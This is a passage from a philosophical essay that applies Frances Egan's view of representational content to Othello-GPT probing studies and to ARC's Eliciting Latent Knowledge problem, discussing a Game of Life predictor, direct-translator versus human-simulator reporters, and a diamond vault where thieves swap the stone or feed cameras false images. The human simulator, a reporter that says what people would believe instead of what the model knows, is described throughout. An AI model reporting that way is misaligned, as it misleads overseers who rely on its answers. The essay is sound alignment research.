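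The rotation result fits Egan's view quite well. The network has much the same structure for both games, so we can't tell from the structure alone which square a direction is about. We also need to know how the names in the input correspond to squares, just as we had to look outside the visex to learn that it was dealing with light.

Descriptions other than ownership also work. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one set of vectors for squares, another for labels, and a way of binding them together. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters. A version that splits each square into a row and a column also did well. Interventions based on any of these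 probes left almost no errors, so we can't use them to determine whether the network has 192 separate features or a smaller set that it combines. Lee and colleagues could recover the linear probes from the new one, and they suggest that the 192 directions may be projections of a richer structure.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compared seven language models instead of relying on probes. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The models' activations were also very similar once aligned, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between models can't establish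 what any of them represents. Seven models could share a structure that correlates equally well with several things.

The main challenge comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They reasoned that a network with a model of the board should rely on it when learning something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. Two scores, each with a maximum of 1, measured whether games that led to the same board got the same label and whether the network distinguished games that led to different boards. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves, the type of network used in the earlier studies, scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84 when given the same examples, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped.

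Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together boards that allow the same next moves. They took one network that had already learned to predict moves and trained it to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had some discs wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly.

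Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe in more detail how the network gets from the board to the moves. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer with short rules, such as "fires when a particular diagonal makes a move legal". Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced the probability of moves made legal by that pattern much more than the probability of moves that were legal for another reason. The rules were stated in terms of "mine" and "yours" from the start, so we can't tell from them whether colours would have worked as well.

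The training data matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games doesn't have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the random-games network could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and between different kinds of illegal move. They haven't yet tested whether the network uses this information.

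Changing the network's internal board reliably changes the moves it predicts. Vafa's results don't undermine this evidence, because they concern how a network learns a new task rather than how it performs the old one. ARC's definition concerns the success of the predictions the network already makes, so the interventions are more relevant to it. But Vafa's results do make it less clear that the network represents the whole board, rather than just whatever determines the legal moves.

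### Convenience or structure?

Li and colleagues chose the description that most people would try first, and it didn't match the way the network organizes its activations. Nanda and colleagues say this shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". These experiments would be good evidence against Egan's view if it were that we can describe a network in whatever way we find convenient. There is also a technical reason to prefer linear probes. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations that reach it, so information that a weighted sum can extract is easier for the rest of the network to use.

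Even so, Nanda and colleagues don't think linearity always picks out one description. A network that computes the gravitational force between two objects might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

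Egan can accept all of this. In her view, the directions inside the network and the conditions they correlate with belong to the theory proper, so experiments can show that one account of them is better than another. Her critics must also claim that the experiments reveal a single content.

That is harder to show, because other descriptions fit the activations nearly as well as "mine" does. A disc belongs to whoever placed it or last flipped it. So, apart from the starting discs, a disc is "mine" if it was placed or last flipped an even number of moves ago, and "yours" if the number is odd. The two descriptions can differ only after a player has had no legal move and missed a turn, so researchers could use such games to test which one fits the network better. It would be harder to decide whether the network represents discs on a board at all, since a program generated the 20 million games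 and no one played them on a real board.

The choice between colour and ownership matters less than it first seems. As long as we keep track of whose turn it is, a state that is wrong about a disc's owner is also wrong about its colour, and a reporter could answer questions in either vocabulary. Choosing between the whole board and whatever determines the legal moves is more like choosing between *fly* and *small dark moving thing*. Suppose the network's internal board has one disc wrong, but the legal moves are the same as on the real board. The network has made a mistake if it represents the whole board, but not if it represents only what determines the legal moves. Training rewarded correct moves, so it did not penalize this error. The critics are right that the network's structure favours ownership over colour, but that does not solve Egan's problem about content.

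### What philosophers look for in a network

According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses Othello-GPT as an example, probes are relevant to theories that treat representation as carrying information. But information alone does not determine a single content, because the activations carry information about colours, owners and legal moves, regardless of who is studying them.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds two more criteria. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarizes her view, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT seems to meet all three criteria for ownership. The probe finds the information, and the interventions show that the network uses it. The interventions also produce activations that are wrong about the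 actual game. None of the criteria mentions the interests of the person applying them, but that person has to propose a property to test, and colour could also meet the criteria.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody using the map to find their way does anything related to ink. Yetman's conditions don't depend on the attributor's interests either.

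Yetman disagrees with Shea's view that representation has to explain success. If you always hold your map of Toronto the wrong way round, you will reliably get lost, but you still have a map. This is a good point, but Shea uses success to choose between contents that correlate with each other. Without that test, several features may meet Yetman's conditions at once, and he remains neutral about what language models represent.

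The definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) leaves more choices to the researcher. A network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the same result as a simple description of the world. The researcher must choose in advance which functions count as simple. If only linear functions count, Othello-GPT has a model of owners but not of colours. If two-layer probes also count, it has both. For worlds too complicated to describe mathematically, Li et al. suggest using descriptions that people can understand. Once the researcher has made these choices, whether the network meets the definition is a matter of fact, but the choices could reasonably depend on what the researcher wants to know.

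Landau and Keren think that a state's content depends on its function in the system and on how later parts of the system use it. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents without specifying a task. This makes content relative to what the system does rather than to what an observer wants. But an observer may still have to choose between tasks. Predicting moves requires only the information that determines which moves are legal, while reporting the board requires information about every disc.

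Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter standard. Wu distinguishes states that correlate with something, states that compress patterns in data, and states that a system uses in a way sensitive to what they are about. For the third kind, a mismatch with the world has to count as an error for the system itself, not just for an observer, which would leave no room for the observer's interests. It is doubtful that Othello-GPT meets this standard. Its later layers partly undo an edit to the board, which could look like error correction, but they also receive unedited information from earlier moves, which may be enough to explain the reversal. Wu adds that Egan's view doesn't remove the question of how a system first becomes a suitable candidate for interpretation.

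Chalmers proposes a running log of a system's beliefs and other attitudes, not just its representations, which he calls *thought logging*. He doesn't list the attributor's interests among its inputs. An extended version would also record the mechanism responsible for each attitude. For Othello, the log might have to distinguish beliefs about a disc's colour from beliefs about whose it is. A person can believe that the disc on D5 is black without believing that it is theirs, perhaps because they have forgotten which colour they are playing. Anyone who treated these as separate beliefs in a log of Othello-GPT would need a reason to include one, the other or both. The linear probes suggest starting with ownership, but they don't show that the network has beliefs.

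### Two meanings of "deflationary"

In debates about AI, "deflationism" often means something different from Egan's view. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use the word for the claim that it is never accurate or appropriate to attribute mental states to language models. They examine two kinds of argument for this claim: that the models' apparent abilities aren't robust, and that the way the models came about explains their behaviour without any need to attribute minds to them.

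Vafa's tests could be used to make an argument of the first kind, that if Othello-GPT had really learned the board, it should have used the board in new tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that a failure may have another explanation. A language model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because its input is divided into chunks instead of letters, so the error is weak evidence that it can't count. Similarly, a network might use a board to predict moves but fail to use it when learning from a few random labels.

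They conclude that neither kind of argument is decisive, and that our ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way and remain open to evidence against them. They are more cautious about consciousness. They don't say that the correct attributions depend on the attributor's interests. They mention Dennett's view that attributing mental states is justified when it helps us predict behaviour, but their argument doesn't rely on it.

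Egan's deflationism is about the relation between a state and its content, and it applies to brains as much as to language models. Someone who accepts it can still say that Othello-GPT knows where the discs are, as a useful gloss on states that really cause its predictions. It is also possible to reject deflationism, holding that nature fixes a single content for every human belief, and still deny that language models have any beliefs. So even if Grzankowski and colleagues are right that we may say a model knows things, ARC would still need to find out whether anything besides our purposes determines which things it knows.

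## A Game of Life predictor and the translation of its states

Researchers had to probe Othello-GPT to find out how it worked, and they still disagree about whether it represents the whole board. Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty in one example by inventing the predictor and specifying how it works. The predictor models every cell of Conway's Game of Life, a simple artificial world, while the people who question it see only counts of cells and think in terms of moving objects. This is ARC's most precise example of the translation problem, and the right translation seems obvious.

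### Cells, counts and objects

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Suppose there are three live cells in a row. The middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the two at the ends have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it is a row again. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape at every step. After four steps it has its original shape again, one cell further along a diagonal.

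The people in ARC's example see only how many cells are live in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, not the individual cells. They infer objects from changes in these numbers, much as we infer an apple from a round red blob. If five live cells seem to be moving from block to block, they infer a "D", their name for an object of size five that travels diagonally. They recognize four other specific types of object and call anything more confusing "active" or "stable". They also have rough rules, such as that an active object emits a D on 2% of steps. Their Ds are gliders, but their model doesn't include how the five cells are arranged.

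The predictor considers complete histories of the grid that obey the rules. It starts with a probability for each history, drops the histories that don't match the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The result is its *posterior*, which it uses to predict future counts. A real predictor would have to approximate this, because there are too many histories to list.

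### Two reporters and four histories

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator (the "intended translator" in this example) looks up the cell pattern for a D, then adds the probabilities of the histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator works out the counts that each history would produce and how confident a person who saw those counts would be that a D was there. It then averages these confidence levels, weighted by the probabilities of the histories.

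In an invented example, the predictor gave four histories probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% before receiving any counts, and the counts so far have ruled out all the others. These four probabilities add up to 10%, so the predictor multiplies each by ten.

| History | Weight | Glider at the place? | Person's confidence from the counts | Added to the direct translator's answer | Added to the human simulator's answer |
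|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.2 | no | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.7 | 0.82 |

In the third history, some debris happens to change the counts exactly as a glider would, which would fool a person. The two answers, 0.7 and 0.82, are fairly close only because this history has a low weight. If the predictor put all its weight on the third history, the direct translator would output 0 and the human simulator would output 0.9.

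### In what sense it knows where the glider is

We can fully explain this predictor's success without mentioning gliders. It uses the true rules, gives some weight to what really happens, and drops whatever doesn't fit the counts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit (a part of a network) as an abstraction of that circuit. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Similarly, the cell-by-cell explanation of the Life predictor is complete but doesn't show where the gliders are.

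On the strict reading of the explanation-based definition, a predictor can know a content only if that content has an explanatory role, so this predictor knows nothing about gliders. The looser reading requires only a state with the right content, but that state is hard to identify. The best candidate is the total weight of the histories that have a glider at the place, which is 0.7 in the invented case. However, the reporter adds up those weights, not the predictor.

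ARC's seven signs of knowledge don't settle the matter either. The last is that the predictor's output should score better in the actual world than it would if the wrong answer were true. Suppose the first history is the real one, so there is a glider. If we imagine the same grid without the glider's five cells, the counts are different and the prediction scores worse. If we instead imagine the third history, which also has no glider, the counts are the same and the prediction scores just as well. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", so whether the predictor passes depends on which counterfactual we choose.

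We can also ask how much work it takes to get the answer out. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson discusses how someone can know that 1591 = 43 × 37 but not know the prime factors of 1591. He suggests that knowing an answer means knowing how to answer a family of similar questions quickly, and a fast method for multiplying numbers isn't a fast method for factoring them. He concedes that a question can belong to more than one family. For example, it's hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but 432,150 is easy if you notice that it ends in 0.

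By this standard, the Life predictor comes close to knowing where the gliders are. Its histories already include every cell at every step, so a reporter only has to compare a few cells with a pattern and add up some weights. Suppose a predictor stored only the starting grid of each history instead. The grid and the rules determine whether there will be a glider at a given place at step 1,000, but a reporter would have to run a thousand steps to find out, so it would be more natural to say that the reporter had worked out the answer. Many predictors are possible between these two, and there is no obvious point at which we should start crediting the reporter with the answer instead of the predictor.

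### ARC's "real" correspondence

In footnote 15 of their report, Christiano and colleagues describe translation as going from the predictor's model to the world, and then from the world to the person's model. They add the condition that the "real" correspondence between each model and the world is what causes that model's predictions to be good.

In the Life example, each of the predictor's variables corresponds to one cell of the real grid, and the person's "D" corresponds to a glider. The direct translator combines these correspondences by looking for the glider pattern in the predictor's cells. ARC's pseudocode represents the second correspondence with a function that takes an object's name and returns its cell pattern, but the function contains only a comment saying so. ARC can fill it in because it invented the example and knows both what the predictor's variables are and what a D is.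 Someone with a real predictor would have to discover the correspondence.

Christiano and colleagues don't have a precise account of these correspondences. They think developing one is a possible way to solve ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one. Their method needs only some cases where the right translation is clear, and they offer Life as an example. If they could solve those cases, they would look for one where it wasn't clear what the reporter should do.

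Without such an account, it is hard to say what is wrong with the human simulator. As *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains, a search for any mapping between the two models might find the human simulator. The footnote's causal condition is meant to require more than a mapping. The person's predictions about Ds are good because Ds usually go with gliders. But they would be just as good if "D" also covered the debris in the third history, which affects the counts in the same way. So the cause of the predictions' success doesn't fully determine what "D" corresponds to, just as correlations in its home environment don't settle whether Egan's Visua represents edges or edgedows.

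### Reasons for being consistent

Christiano and colleagues have another idea, the one that excited them most in 2021, which is to tell the two reporters apart by why their answers fit what people expect. People expect a D at one place to be one cell further along the diagonal four steps later, and both reporters give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor applies the rules of Life, which move a glider that way, while the human simulator's answers fit because it searches for stories that a person would find consistent.

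They use "reason" to mean, roughly, a way of verifying that the answers will be consistent. The least informative way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check, but there is often a shorter one. If one neuron represents that the diamond is in the room at ten minutes and another that it is there at eleven, a large weight between them may be enough to explain why the two answers usually agree. For the direct translator in Life, we could verify consistency by applying the rules four times to a glider on a small patch of empty grid. For the human simulator, we would first have to explain why the predicted counts look the way they do, and then how a person would interpret them.

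They suggest training reporters to have simpler reasons, or reasons that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. They also suggest treating the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the person and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter matches the parts of their models that correspond to the same part of it. If only one candidate reporter in a million does this, we should believe that a given reporter does only if we are over a million times more likely to find its reason under this hypothesis than for a random reporter. A reporter's consistency is much weaker evidence if it has machinery that searches for consistent stories, because the machinery explains the consistency.

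The proposal is vague, as Christiano and colleagues admit, and the hypothesis assumes the correspondence that footnote 15 does not explain. The proposal could still help rule out the human simulator, but it is less useful for choosing between two translations that both depend on the predictor's cells.

The same difficulty affects *interpretability*, the attempt to understand networks by examining their internal workings. Christiano and colleagues ask how researchers, or the tools they build, decide which interpretation of a network is correct. If a single neuron seems to stand for the diamond, researchers can examine its connections to make sure it doesn't stand for what a person would think about the diamond. But if the translation is more complicated than the predictor, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure the researchers hoped to find.

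### What the word "glider" settles

Someone who believes in a single correct translation could say that the meaning of the word "glider" determines it. A glider moving in a given direction goes through four arrangements of cells, and there are four directions, so "glider" covers sixteen arrangements. On this view, our interests lead us to ask about gliders rather than something else, but the cells determine the answer.

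The people in ARC's example don't know these arrangements, but that needn't matter, since people talked about water long before they knew what it was made of. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us their code. Discovering its rules for ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we found how the code corresponds to ordinary things, the match might be obvious. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, could be enough to pick out diamonds in a model that uses only quarks.

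But the word leaves some cases open. Suppose the five cells in the second history form a glider's shape for only one step, because nearby debris immediately breaks it up. ARC's direct translator only checks for the pattern, so it would still count this history and answer 0.7. If a D has to travel diagonally, the second history doesn't count and the answer is 0.4.

Christiano later changed his mind about what words like "glider" should refer to. On the older view, anything with the right arrangement of cells or atoms would count. In a 2022 ARC post, he imagines scientists who have just two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. The second sensor often fires 100 steps after the first, and the scientists use "glider" for whatever usually causes this. He applies the same idea to strawberries and concludes that an exact atomic copy of a strawberry wouldn't count as one, because its properties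 go together for an unusual reason. He first saw this conclusion as a flaw in the approach. Both views fit nearly every strawberry anyone has eaten, so ordinary use of the word doesn't decide between them.

Egan could say that choosing between 0.7 and 0.4 is choosing a gloss. But her opponent has a good reply for this predictor. The posterior assigns one probability to the pattern being there and another to a travelling glider being there, and neither probability depends on our interests. We just have to say which of the two we're asking about, without deciding which one the predictor really represents, and ARC could ask people to do that.

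This reply works because the predictor distinguishes everything the two questions distinguish. Suppose a simpler predictor has no variables for cells and only tracks whether five live cells seem to be travelling between blocks. It treats the first three histories as one possibility, with a weight of 0.9, and predicts the counts just as well. We could say that it assigns 0.9 to a glider, or to something that affects the counts like a glider. Knowing exactly what "glider" means doesn't settle which, because the predictor has no separate states for the two possibilities. Egan's view is much more plausible for this predictor than for ARC's. A reporter could avoid the choice by saying that the predictor doesn't distinguish the two, but only if somebody had already decided not to treat the state as being about gliders.

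### When the map does the work

A translation can also seem to find knowledge that the predictor doesn't have. A reporter with its own copy of the rules of Life could work out what is happening from the counts, without using the predictor's histories. Its answers might be excellent, but they would come from its own calculations and wouldn't show that the predictor knew anything.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this the waterfall argument. Suppose a waterfall always goes from state *a* to *x*, from *b* to *y* and from *c* to *z*. If we label *a*, *b* and *c* as 1, 2 and 3, and *x*, *y* and *z* as 2, 3 and 1, the waterfall turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. With enough states and the right labels, we could say it plays chess. Some philosophers conclude that the meaning of any computation depends on an observer.

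Aaronson answers that to choose a move with the waterfall, we would need a fast way to turn a chess position into a state of the water and the resulting state back into a move. Any program that could do this would almost certainly be solving the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs similar time and memory. If so, we can say, without referring to anyone's interests, that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess. In his view, a claim that two computations are equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem alone.

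This suggests testing a reporter by removing the predictor's inner states and seeing what the reporter can still do. Without the histories, the direct translator has a list of cell patterns but nothing to compare them with. The human simulator is unaffected because it needs only the predicted counts.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state, since the human simulator always gives the same answer when the observations are the same. But a reporter could pass this less careful test by using the state as a source of random numbers. In the invented case, it could use some irrelevant feature of the cells to say "glider" 82% of the time. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but contain no more information about gliders than the counts do.

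We could test a map more thoroughly by intervening, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats a simple algorithm as a correct description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network. The direct translator should do well on this test, because deleting a glider's cells changes the later counts roughly as a person would expect if a D disappeared.

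But complicated enough maps can pass this test too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof relies on five assumptions, including that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from a layer and arrange the information to fit whichever algorithm we choose.

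They also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable for the order of the names. With a complex map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly in interventions, although they couldn't do the task. With a linear map, even the fully trained model only came close to a perfect match.

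The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call that map an extreme case of overfitting, and they don't prove that it can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their experiments are more worrying for ARC, because in those they learned the maps from data. More encouragingly, simpler maps became good enough as training went on. How simple a map can be and still work therefore seems to reflect something about the network itself, though Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

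### Limits on size and computing time

One remedy is to limit a reporter's size or running time. A tight limit would exclude a reporter that ran its own simulation of Life, because working out the grid from the counts is the hard part of the prediction. It might not exclude the human simulator, which only has to do what the person does.

Christiano and colleagues first hoped that a limit on size and running time would exclude the human simulator and leave the direct translator. The human simulator needs a copy of the person's whole model, while the direct translator needs only a description of how each object appears in the predictor's model. For gliders, that description is a few small patterns. But Life also has much larger moving patterns, and the direct translator has to list and check every cell in them. A pattern of a million cells needs a million entries, even if the person's theory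 of it is little more than "it moves diagonally". Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human simulator's grow more slowly. For large enough objects, a limit would therefore exclude the direct translator and leave the human simulator.

Another of their proposals, closer to the test of taking the predictor away, is to penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors. The direct translator depends on how one predictor represents things, while the human simulator works with any predictor that represents the observations in the same way. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing what the predictor should look like, checking a few of its states at random, and giving nonsensical answers if they were wrong. Memorizing a complicated predictor would make the reporter much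 larger. The Life predictor may have an enormous number of cells, but they all follow the same few rules, so memorizing it could add little to the reporter's size.

Limits on the map also rely on the predictor storing its information in a form that is easy to find and read. In Life, a reporter can find the information about a cell because each place on the grid has its own variables. The Alignment Research Center points out that another predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language, where the position of a fact depends on what the predictor happened to record first. An honest reporter would have to search the list and learn the language, so it might need far more computing time than the limit that worked for Life allows.

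## The diamond in the vault and the worst-case requirement

The Life predictor has a variable for every cell, so anyone who can say exactly what they mean by "glider" can work out the answer from its states. Nobody has specified the inside of the vault's predictor in that way. Suppose researchers open one and find a state, V, that is active when the diamond is going to stay on its pedestal and inactive when a thief is going to carry it off in plain view. They could gloss V in at least three ways:

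- the diamond is in the vault (the diamond gloss);
- the cameras will show a diamond (the camera gloss);
- a person watching would say the diamond is there (the viewer gloss).

In the table, the cameras "show a diamond" if the footage looks as though it contains one.

| Situation | Diamond gloss | Camera gloss | Viewer gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | true | true | true |
| A thief takes it in plain view | false | false | false |
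| A thief swaps it for a good fake | false | true | true |
| A thief feeds the cameras false images and takes it | false | true | true |

Suppose V is also active in the last two situations, because the predictor correctly predicts the usual footage. V is then inaccurate under the diamond gloss and accurate under the other two. Similarly, the frog's state was inaccurate about a pellet only if it meant *fly*.

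Clumsy tampering can separate the camera gloss from the viewer gloss. If a thief tapes a snapshot of the diamond over the lens and leaves the tape showing, the cameras show a diamond, but nobody watching would say it was there. ARC's easy training cases can include tampering like this. But because people judge the easy cases correctly, none of them can separate the diamond gloss from the viewer gloss.

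### What is normal for a predictor

The ecological component of Egan's account covers only normal conditions, and it narrows the choice of content but doesn't settle it. If the first two rows of the table are the normal conditions, V fits all three glosses equally well.

Egan's precis doesn't seem to give us a way to choose. Egan counts a run of a process as accurate when the state's normal stimulus conditions cause it, and as a mistake when they don't. By this test, V is mistaken about a good fake if we describe V's normal cause as a diamond, but not if we describe it as anything that reflects light the way a diamond does, because a good fake does that too.

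It also isn't obvious which conditions are normal. The reporter's training labels cover only easy cases, but Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that the predictor itself may need training on increasingly sophisticated plans. The predictor's normal conditions would then include swaps and hacked cameras. V would correlate much more reliably with diamond-like footage than with diamonds, which counts against the diamond gloss, and some other state might correlate with the swaps.

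The predictor's success doesn't settle the matter either. On Egan's account, theorists of vision and reaching assume that we succeed at these tasks and try to explain how. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed at its task, which is to eat. The predictor's task is to predict footage, and it does this well in all four rows. If we say V is mistaken about the fake, we are judging it by the owner's task of guarding a diamond rather than by the predictor's own task.

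### Adding an interest to the requirement

Suppose the predictor also has a state T, which is active when a plan includes a swap. Every Friday a jeweller presses an electronic tester against the stone in front of the cameras, and a light turns green for a diamond or red for glass. The predictor uses T to predict the colour of the light.

On Monday a thief swaps the diamond for glass, and the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault. V and T are both active. The owner wants an answer that takes T into account, which is "no". A programmer who wants to know why the predicted frames contain a sparkling patch might look only at V and say that the diamond is in the vault, just as someone debugging a video game might say that the treasure is in the chest.

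We can write the worst-case requirement as: for every predictor and question, report K(predictor, question), where K gives the answer that the predictor knows. If Egan is right, K needs a third input, the interest. K(predictor, question, interest) is "no" for the owner and "yes" for the programmer, although both are asking about the same predictor in the same words. The requirement then has at least three possible readings:

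- We fix the questioner's interest in advance, and the reporter has to be right relative to that interest for every predictor and question.
- For every predictor and question, the reporter has to be right relative to every reasonable interest.
- For every predictor and question, the reporter has to be right relative to some interest or other.

If any interest is enough to settle which answer is right, the human simulator passes. Someone might only want to know how convincing the footage will be. For that person, the right answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is whatever a viewer would say, and the human simulator always gives that answer. This gloss, on which the predicted footage is about viewers' opinions, even satisfies Egan's condition that a state must track what it is about, since the prediction tracks those opinions very well.

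We might try to exclude the human simulator by its structure instead. The essay *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator's fault is that it works out answers for itself without consulting the predictor, as many other possible reporters do, and not that it wants to look good to people. Training on questions that people can answer gives such a reporter no way to learn to answer harder ones, even if it aims to be honest. On this view, we need a reporter with the structure of a direct translator, and whether it has that structure doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This is a good reason to reject the human simulator. But a reporter that reads V alone and one that reads V together with T both consult the predictor, and they disagree about the swap.

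Requiring the reporter to be right relative to every reasonable interest has the opposite problem. All three glosses agree when the diamond is safe or visibly gone, so the reporter can answer then. After a swap, if the programmer's interest is reasonable, "yes" is wrong for the owner and "no" is wrong for the programmer. The reporter could say something both accept, such as that the cameras will show a diamond until Friday and then a red light, but that only describes the footage, which the predictor already supplies. We could rule the programmer's interest unreasonable for this question, but then we would be starting to fix the interest in advance.

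As ARC words it, the requirement only forbids the reporter from giving an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. "Unambiguously" could mean that the answer must count as worse under every reasonable interest. One reasonable interest under which it doesn't would then be enough to excuse the reporter, so the requirement is closer to the permissive reading than it looks. The human simulator still fails in ARC's examples because ARC separately requires the question to be unambiguously about something in the world, which excludes interests in what viewers would say. This condition doesn't determine which of the predictor's states are about the diamond.

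Fixing the questioner's interest in advance is the most promising reading, but the specification has to do more than record that the owner wants to keep the diamond. Suppose a predictor has V and nothing like T. We could choose the gloss closest to what the owner cares about, as a biologist might call the frog's state *fly*. V then means that the diamond is in the vault, and a faithful reporter says "yes" even after a swap. Or we could choose the gloss safest for the owner to rely on. V then means only that the cameras will show a diamond, and a faithful reporter says that the predictor has no view about the diamond itself. Both choices serve the same interest, so the specification also needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule has to work for predictors nobody has seen yet.

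### When the predictor has to tell the difference

ARC has a good reply to this. If the predictor has to distinguish a real diamond from a fake to get the footage right, its states differ in the two cases, and not every gloss will fit them. If it doesn't have to, and nothing in it separates the two cases, it has no hidden knowledge for a reporter to reveal.

The Friday test shows how prediction can force a model to distinguish the diamond from glass. Suppose one plan in a hundred includes a swap for glass. A predictor that ignored swaps could do no better than to predict a green light with 99% probability every week. It would usually be right, but after a swap it would give the actual result a probability of only 1%, and training penalizes such errors heavily. A predictor can avoid these errors if it works out on Monday what the thief did and keeps that information until Friday.

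Once it does this, we can rule out some glosses without consulting anyone's interests. T doesn't mean that a person watching would notice something wrong, because it is active all week while people notice nothing. It might mean only that the light will be red on Friday. To find out, we could give the predictor a plan in which the thief also rigs the tester to turn green. If T stays active and another state handles the rigged tester, T correlates with the fake, not with the red light. Other predictions might provide similar evidence, such as that the glass will get scratched and that a buyer will complain. If one state contributes to all these predictions, the obvious connection is that the stone is a fake. Orlandi makes the general point that a plausible content has to suit the way the mechanism operates, the system it belongs to and its environment.

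Christiano and colleagues expect most predictors to be like this. If a model predicts a normal picture because a convincing fake will replace the diamond, they think it very likely understands that the diamond is gone. If it can also predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases, it should know how to apply the word "diamond" to this one.

Suppose instead that the owner seals the vault and nobody ever touches the stone again, so no later frame depends on whether it is real. A predictor might learn that a certain kind of plan leaves the picture unchanged, without working out whether the thief swapped the diamond or gave up at the door. If its reporter says "yes" after a swap, the answer is false, but the predictor didn't know the true one. ARC allows this because it requires only that reporters reveal what predictors know.

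The reply depends on what counts as a difference between a predictor's states. If any difference in the activations counts, nearly every predictor distinguishes a swap from a failed robbery, because the two plans contain different actions and the actions are part of the input. That would make it too easy for a predictor to qualify as knowing. We therefore have to decide which differences matter, and Mace and Roskies doubt that anyone can do this without already having a content in mind.

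We can avoid most of this difficulty by counting only differences that affect the predictions. If switching off the state that marks the fake's arrival makes the predicted footage show an empty pedestal, the predictor was using that state.

Even so, a predictor may distinguish a diamond from some fakes and not others. Moissanite, another gemstone, conducts heat so well that it can pass as diamond on testers that measure heat conduction. If the jeweller uses that type of tester, keeping track of swaps for glass improves the predictor's predictions, but keeping track of swaps for moissanite doesn't. T is active after a swap for glass, and a reporter that omits it has clearly failed. After a swap for moissanite, V is active and T is not, just as when the diamond is safe, so there is no sign of the swap for the reporter to omit.

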